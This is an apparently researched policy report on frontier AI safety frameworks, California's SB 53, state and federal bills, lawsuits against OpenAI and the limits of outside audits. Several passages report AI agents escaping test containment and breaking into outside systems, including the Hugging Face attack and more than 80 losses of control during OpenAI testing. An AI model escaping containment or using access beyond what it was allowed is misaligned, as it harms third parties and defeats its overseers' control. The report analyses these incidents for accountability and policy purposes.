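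Google promises new tests when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult reasoning benchmark, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk tests. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing tests applied, and later added that further tests by Google had confirmed the launch was safe. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that users had spent those seven days on an unannounced new model. Nobody outside the company can tell whether Google ran the extra tests. If it did, it may have kept its promise to test and only been late in publishing.

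The Midas Project looks for breaches and doesn't count the releases in which companies did what they had promised, so its list can't show how often companies break their commitments.

### Allegations under California law

Since January 2026, Senate Bill 53 has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and barred them from misleading the public about doing so, which makes some of these disputes possible legal violations. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan reported that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Johnston called the alleged violation embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it when it likes, as long as it follows the current version and is honest about it.

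By late November there appeared to be no public finding that any company had broken SB 53. The most serious case so far relies on other laws. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging unfair competition and public nuisance. California's unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the state could use it to allege breaches of other statutes.

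The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments. By its account, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped the test environment.

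OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that this is the company's own count and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state wants court orders, penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct. No court has ruled on any of this.

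OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He pointed to steps the company had taken since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening safeguards, Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported. The four testing incidents described earlier support his point that the problem is widespread, but they aren't evidence against the allegation that OpenAI broke its own rules.

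Four advocacy groups separately sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies the same month. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they argue that the developers have no realistic plan to prevent continued harm. Only the Attorney General can sue over breaches of SB 53's publishing and reporting duties, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). That is probably why the groups sued under the older Unfair Competition Law.

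### What outsiders can check

System cards are the main public evidence of how a company applied its framework. The company writes them, but they can still be revealing. OpenAI admitted on page 29 of its GPT-5.3-Codex card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, and critics used this against the company. A company that published less would have given critics less evidence.

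A clean record is weak evidence that a company keeps its commitments. If a company broke ten commitments in a year and outsiders had a one in ten chance of noticing each breach, they would miss all ten about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). The companies with the fewest known breaches may be careful, or they may disclose less.

Government officials can see somewhat more. Under SB 53, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models. Frontier developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this design as trusting companies to manage the risks while letting government check their claims, and concludes that California still needs a stronger system of evaluation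 and assessment. The OpenAI case supports that conclusion. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. It also says OpenAI has left detailed questions about the incidents unanswered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively, but the state still doesn't have a full list of the incidents, even though it has the power to demand documents.

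In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic is paying for the evaluation. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

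The arrangement with METR looks stronger. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the three levels of access that Anthropic is developing.

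| Level | Access | Publication | Known evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

METR can report a breach that Anthropic would rather keep private, though a redaction might remove the detail that proves it. METR has promised to describe the limits of its access in its report. But METR helped shape Anthropic's policy and its first tests, so a second evaluator that had no part in writing the frameworks would make the findings more convincing.

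The companies have promised more outside review than has taken place. SecureBio has published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report, and in October it was reviewing the next report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, investigated the Hugging Face attack, and METR then began looking into Anthropic's incidents. Each of these reviews covers one subject or event, and no published audit appears to have checked a company's conduct against its whole framework.

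On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that commits them to use outside auditors and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The National Law Review notes that the accord is voluntary and does not specify who qualifies as independent, what auditors must test or whether anyone must publish the results. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has predicted that the outside audits California left out of the law could return under the next governor.

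### Audit results that would settle the question

Agreement among published frameworks is evidence of what companies do only to the extent that someone can check whether the companies follow them. Outsiders can confirm that most of these companies publish safety reports, and that some have added safeguards or delayed work to their own disadvantage. They can't confirm that the twelve companies usually follow their frameworks, because they see only the cases that become public.

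An auditor could begin by checking a random sample of the commitments made by Alder's developer. If the company had met all 59 commitments in a sample, she could be 95 per cent confident that it breaks fewer than one in twenty (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). But most of the sampled commitments would be routine, such as updating the document on time. She would also need to examine every decision in which a model came near a threshold, because following the framework then might have delayed a product.

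For each close decision, the auditor would need to know when the company received the test results, put the safeguards in place, and wrote down its interpretation of the rule. Private interviews with staff, which METR has proposed, could reveal whether anyone had pressed for a lower rating. The auditor would also have to choose which cases to examine and report any that the company withheld.

As with Responsible Care, an audit shows little if the text it checks is weak. Gallagher expects an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its SB 53 document, because the company designed it to be easy to satisfy. An auditor should therefore report how many of the commitments a company could have broken at all.

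Suppose auditors examined 20 close decisions across several companies. If the required safeguards were in place before release in 19 of them, under interpretations the companies had written before seeing the results, the shared thresholds would describe what firms do. If the companies had reinterpreted the rule after a bad result in eight or ten of the 20, the thresholds would mostly describe what firms do when complying requires little sacrifice.

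## Whether the shared elements could become a legal minimum

Outsiders can rarely confirm that companies keep their promises, so a legislature might prefer to write some of those promises into law. It could do this in three ways, which differ in how good the promises have to be.

A city council worried about fires in rented flats could require each landlord to publish a fire safety policy and follow it. This would help even if the council had no opinion on smoke alarms, because tenants could read the policy, compare it with others and complain if the landlord ignored it. The council could also require a working alarm in every flat, whatever the landlord's policy says. It would then have to believe that landlords can afford alarms and that alarms make flats safer. Or it could protect landlords from lawsuits if they test their alarms every month. It would then have to believe that monthly testing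 is enough, because a tenant hurt in a building that needed sprinklers would have nobody to sue.

Safety frameworks can enter the law in several ways. Legislators can require developers to publish and follow a framework while assuming little about whether its contents are adequate. A legal minimum requires a particular safeguard of every covered developer, so legislators have to believe that the safeguard is feasible and better than not having it. A safe harbour shields a firm from liability if it has followed a named standard, so it is justified only if that standard is adequate.

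A safeguard can work well as a legal minimum but badly as a safe harbour. In the earlier example, loose filters cost a firm $2 million a year and averted $25 million of expected harm, while strict filters cost $10 million and averted $50 million. A firm bearing 40% of the harm would choose strict filters, and a law requiring at least loose ones wouldn't change that choice. But if a safe harbour shielded firms with loose filters from liability, the firm would bear only the 10% of the harm that damages its own business. It would then switch to loose filters, leaving the public $17 million a year worse off.

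### What the existing laws require

California's *SB 53* mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Staff who analysed the bill for the California Assembly wrote that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. A large developer must describe how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework, so it has to discuss common practice but does not necessarily have to adopt it.

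New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. One version would have barred developers from releasing high-risk models in the state. According to CSIS, the final text omitted this ban and moved close to California's law.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state's governor signed the act on 6 July and that it requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The audit is a legal minimum, since a developer must have one even if its framework never mentions audits. But the developer still writes much of what the auditor will check it against. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the act also encourages, but does not require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practices.

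Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national compliance standard, because developers offer their models everywhere. But Illinois's framework and audit duties don't begin until January 2028, and most of what the three states' laws share concerns documents and reports.

The European Union's AI Act sets broader minimums, requiring developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act leaves the details to the Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily. Signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until formal European standards exist. This gives them a limited safe harbour with the regulator but doesn't protect them from claims by people a model injures. The code's safety chapter also requires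 outside evaluation, but according to CSIS, a developer can skip it if the model is similar to one already considered safe or if the developer can't find suitable experts.

The White House accord of September 2026 fits none of these categories, because nobody can take the six companies that signed it to court for breaking the accord itself.

### Making rules now or gathering evidence first

CSIS tracked revisions to several state bills and found that modest ones mirroring company practice became law while more demanding ones failed. California's vetoed 2024 bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, a requirement missing from the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. After SB 53 passed, New York and Massachusetts quickly moved their bills towards it, which CSIS calls a possible "lock-in effect".

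A bill that resembles company practice can still fail. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

CSIS does not conclude that the surviving measures are enough. It points to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from the public, a decision no authority could have compelled, and expects the case for compulsory restraint to grow stronger. In June 2026 the federal government did use export controls to block foreigners' access to Mythos and Fable, but those controls restrict who may have a model and are poorly suited to judging whether its safeguards are good enough.

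*Trust but Verify*, which Scott Singer wrote with Marta Ziosi and eleven others for the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026, defends starting with disclosure. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policy, while waiting leaves the public exposed. The report presents SB 53 as a way out, because legislators can use companies' disclosures to write better rules. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing the 2024 bill.

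This plan works only if the evidence arrives, and California says OpenAI has left detailed questions about its incidents unanswered. The companies can also lower their commitments while the legislature is learning. And some rules, such as requiring developers to test powerful models before selling them, are justified without another year of disclosures.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in a paper that SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal standard. A developer that finds a catastrophic risk in a model already on sale has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. A company could write in its safety framework that it does almost nothing about such risks because it considers them unimportant, and it could drop any commitment by publishing a new version of the framework. The group wants a federal agency to set standards instead, including minimum safety measures drawn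 from the industry's own commitments.

Americans for Responsible Innovation offered the RAISE Act as a better model because the version New York's legislators passed required reasonable safeguards. The final text dropped the ban on releasing high-risk models, which strengthens the group's complaint but weakens its best example. The group and Carnegie also disagree less than they appear to. Carnegie calls SB 53 a first step that should not be the last, and the group calls it a good first step. They differ mainly on whether Congress should take the next step now.

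### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would come closest to making the shared elements a legal minimum. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. A new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and would review them at least once a year. Developers would have to explain how they incorporate "widely-accepted" industry practices and identify thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They would also have to publish a justification within 30 days of any significant change to their framework.

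The bill treats following a safety framework and having a good one as separate questions. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they had followed their frameworks. The very largest would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards were acceptable. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), breaches could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The summary does not mention any protection from lawsuits for developers that pass.

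The bill sets a weak test for safeguards, requiring them only to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Alder, the hypothetical model, brings its users $2 billion in benefits a year and has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $1 billion, so Alder passes. Better filters might cost $50 million and halve the chance of disaster, saving an expected $500 million, but the test wouldn't require them because Alder already passes. The people exposed to the disaster might also reasonably reject a risk whose benefits go to others. Adequate protection would therefore depend largely on the official's minimum requirements.

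The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves room for an argument like the one in the companies' relative-risk clauses. It covers only help with weapons that is "not publicly available", so Alder's developer could argue that its model's help falls outside the definition because anyone can download an equally helpful rival model. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than an AI model of this kind, so the drafters apparently didn't want rivals' models to serve as an excuse. They could say so more clearly.

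The word "floor" has another meaning in the debate over this bill. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that in November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws survive. Her office had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

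Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026. Democrats had won both chambers in November, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists proposals ranging from compulsory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence. But Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the three speakers at a Washington panel on 1 December doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

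### What a floor would gain and what it could cost

A legal minimum based on common practice is likely to be feasible, because companies can hardly call a safeguard impossible if most of them already promise it. It would also stop companies from weakening their frameworks below that minimum. xAI removed its specific capability thresholds in August 2025, and Google DeepMind took the numbers out of some of its own. SB 53 still allows changes like these.

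A legal minimum would also bind the least careful company. In the earlier example of four firms with equally capable models, three loosened their filters because the fourth had weak ones. If the law had required all four to stop 99 attacks in 100, none could have used another's weak filters as a reason to loosen its own.

A legal minimum protects only what legislators put into it. If they had copied the frameworks of late 2025, they would have found Anthropic's general rule against deploying a model without the required safeguards, but a year later they would have found only a promise to delay in two narrow situations. A law drafted from current practice would therefore omit any commitments the companies had recently dropped.

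A legal minimum could freeze weak practice, because detailed rules can go out of date quickly. For example, a 2024 law might have required strong safeguards for any model that beat experts on written biology questions. Most leading models now do, but the laboratory trial found no clear sign that mid-2025 models helped novices finish the core tasks. The FRONTIER Act's yearly reviews would help keep the rules current, but the official could raise the bill's computing threshold and not lower it. A smaller model as dangerous as today's largest would therefore stay outside the law until Congress acted. California's governor gave a similar reason for his 2024 veto, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones.

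A minimum can become a maximum through law or habit. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, complained that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Trahan's November change answers this complaint. Habit is harder to prevent by law. Before Deepwater Horizon, oil companies followed the weaker American rules in American waters, though the same companies operated much more safely in the North Sea. A law can reduce this danger by leaving companies open to negligence claims when meeting the minimum is not enough.

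A legal minimum based on METR's list would favour incumbents, because it would cost least for the companies whose frameworks METR used to make the list. Cohere, whose framework has four of the nine elements, would have to write thresholds for weapons risks that its enterprise models may not pose. Compliance would also take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If an audit cost $5 million a year, it would take 1 per cent of the revenue of a developer earning $500 million and 0.02 per cent of the revenue of one earning $25 billion.

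The current laws mostly avoid this problem by exempting smaller companies. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. CSIS identified only three such models, by xAI and OpenAI, from public estimates in May 2026. Anthropic has also written a framework to comply with SB 53, so the estimates evidently miss some models, but few companies are covered.

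Smaller firms have a stronger complaint about who writes the details, because much the same large companies advised on all the texts CSIS compared. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic has also given members of Congress its own draft bill, which would override some state laws and let the government halt a model only through a federal judge. Exempting a company like Cohere now doesn't give it a say in rules it will have to follow if it grows.

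Like negligence claims, fines for breaking a framework make vague promises safer for companies than precise ones. A legal minimum weakens this incentive because it applies however vague a company's framework is. But if a regulator sets the minimum at whatever most companies promise, it creates a similar incentive across the industry. Suppose six of twelve companies promise to stage a theft of dummy model weights each year. If a seventh made the same promise, a majority would have made it, and the regulator might then require it of everyone. The seventh company's rivals would prefer that it not make the promise, and its own lawyers might too.

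Regulators can avoid this by basing the required level of a safeguard on something other than the frameworks, such as RAND's scale of attackers or independent test results. At the December panel, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, suggested something similar for audits. He said lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure, and recommended drawing on established standards organisations.

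### Why companies can't simply agree on a minimum

The leading developers could try to agree on a common minimum, but American antitrust law prohibits agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. If several developers agreed not to sell any model until its filters passed a certain test, a court might treat this as an agreement to restrict supply. A safety motive would not necessarily protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to unsafe structures.

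Agreements on how to test models or detect intruders are less risky because each company can still decide what to sell and when. Private agreement is therefore easiest on the measures that restrict competition least and hardest on commitments to halt. The companies have been weakening those commitments, and several say they would accept them only if others did the same.

Legislation avoids most of this difficulty because a company that obeys a statute has made no agreement with its rivals. Since *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court has held that federal antitrust law does not prohibit states from restricting competition themselves. Companies may also lobby together for such laws, though officials can still suspect their motives, as the Federal Trade Commission's chairman did when he warned of "moat digging". A statute also binds developers that would never have joined a private agreement.

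The protection weakens if a state delegates its rule-making power to the companies it regulates. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court denied antitrust immunity to a state board that practising dentists controlled, because the state did not actively supervise it. The board had driven cheaper competitors out of the teeth-whitening business. If a state let the planned body run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set binding rules, state officials would probably have to review those rules for the immunity to apply.

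### Testing each element

A shared element is a stronger candidate for a legal minimum if most firms have adopted it, outsiders can check it, and evidence shows that it works. The counts below come from METR's December 2025 comparison, which predates Anthropic's revisions.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Can an outsider check it? | What supports it | Legal use it could bear now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
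| Deployment mitigations | 12 | Yes, by attacking the released model | Some jailbreaks now take much longer to find, though testers still find them | Floor, based on independent attacks |
| Accountability | 12 | Partly, through an audit | Reviews preceded added safeguards in 2025 but may not have caused them | Floor, as in Illinois |
| Update policy | 12 | Yes, from the published versions | It makes changes visible, including harmful ones | Duty to publish, with reasons for each change |
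| Weight security | 11 | Only with inside access | Established computer security practice, but no published staged theft | Floor, based on a named type of attacker |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Yes for the wording, with difficulty for the result | Tests measure knowledge better than practical help | Duty to publish, with a floor on precision |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Yes, from dated records of tests and safeguards | A safeguard that isn't ready protects nobody | Floor |
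| Evaluation timing | 9 | Yes, from dated records | A developer can't respond to abilities it hasn't looked for | Floor |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Only with inside access | Little experience of companies keeping the promise | Duty to publish and follow |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 | Yes, by repeating tests on an unfiltered model | Weak testing understates what a model can do | Floor for the largest developers |

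None of the nine shared elements is yet enough to justify a legal safe harbour. Even filters, which testers have studied most, fail against skilled attackers. A developer could have all nine elements and still have an inadequate version of each.

Capability thresholds are widespread, but the frameworks share no common threshold that legislators could adopt. Legislators could instead require developers to state, for each threshold, who the model would be helping, what that help is compared with and how much help would cross the threshold, in more specific terms than "significant". They could also fix the date of the comparison, so that a rival's newer model would not raise the baseline.

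Legislators face a similar choice about the security of model weights, because the companies aim to stop different attackers. A law could require companies to protect any model past a dangerous-capability threshold against organised criminals, which is roughly what several already promise in their frameworks. It could leave out protection against hostile states until a trial shows who can achieve it.

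A legal minimum on halting deployment could be simple. If Alder's framework requires filters once a model crosses its biological threshold, the law would forbid Alder to release the model until the filters are in place. This would be less strict than the ban in New York's earlier bill, because the law would rely on the developer's own judgement that the filters are necessary. But it would give developers another reason to set thresholds high, so it would work only alongside rules on how thresholds are written.

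Legislators also don't have to limit themselves to what the frameworks share. Containing a model during tests is not among METR's nine elements, but containment failures let models from four developers break into outside systems in 2026. It would be inexpensive to require developers to check that a hacking test has no open internet connection and to have someone watch the traffic.

### A floor at the median or at the peer ceiling

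Legislators would still have to decide how demanding each provision should be. SaferAI's scores offer two reference points. The median framework scored 18 per cent, and a framework combining the companies' best provisions would score 54 per cent.

A floor at the median overall score, 18 per cent, would change very little. xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere scored below it, and raising all five to 18 would lift the average of the twelve companies from about 19 to 21.5. Among the five companies that SaferAI counted as leading in model capabilities, only xAI would have to improve, by two points. On some criteria, such as having an executive risk officer, the median score was zero, so the floor would require nothing. A median floor would mainly stop leading companies from falling further, which has some value after the past year's revisions.

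A legal minimum set at the peer ceiling, which combines the strongest provisions from all the companies' frameworks, would require every company to improve, because none reached it. Some company has published each provision, but no company has shown that it can carry out all of them together. If a legislature required OpenAI to match a promise that Naver had never had to keep, it could not assume that a company releasing a new frontier model every few months could keep it.

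Legislators could set the legal minimum differently for each group of criteria. In governance, a minimum close to the highest standard would be reasonable, because companies could adopt arrangements that banks and nuclear operators already use. In risk analysis, a demanding minimum would mostly lead companies to invent numbers, so requiring them to publish their reasoning makes more sense for now.

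Illinois has already written one of the frameworks' most demanding commitments into law. From 2028, it will require yearly independent audits, like those G42 promised, of every large developer the law covers. Similar requirements failed in California and New York, so the Illinois law is not evidence that the industry has accepted them. The first audits will show what they cost and whether there are enough qualified auditors, which legislators elsewhere would need to know before copying the rule.
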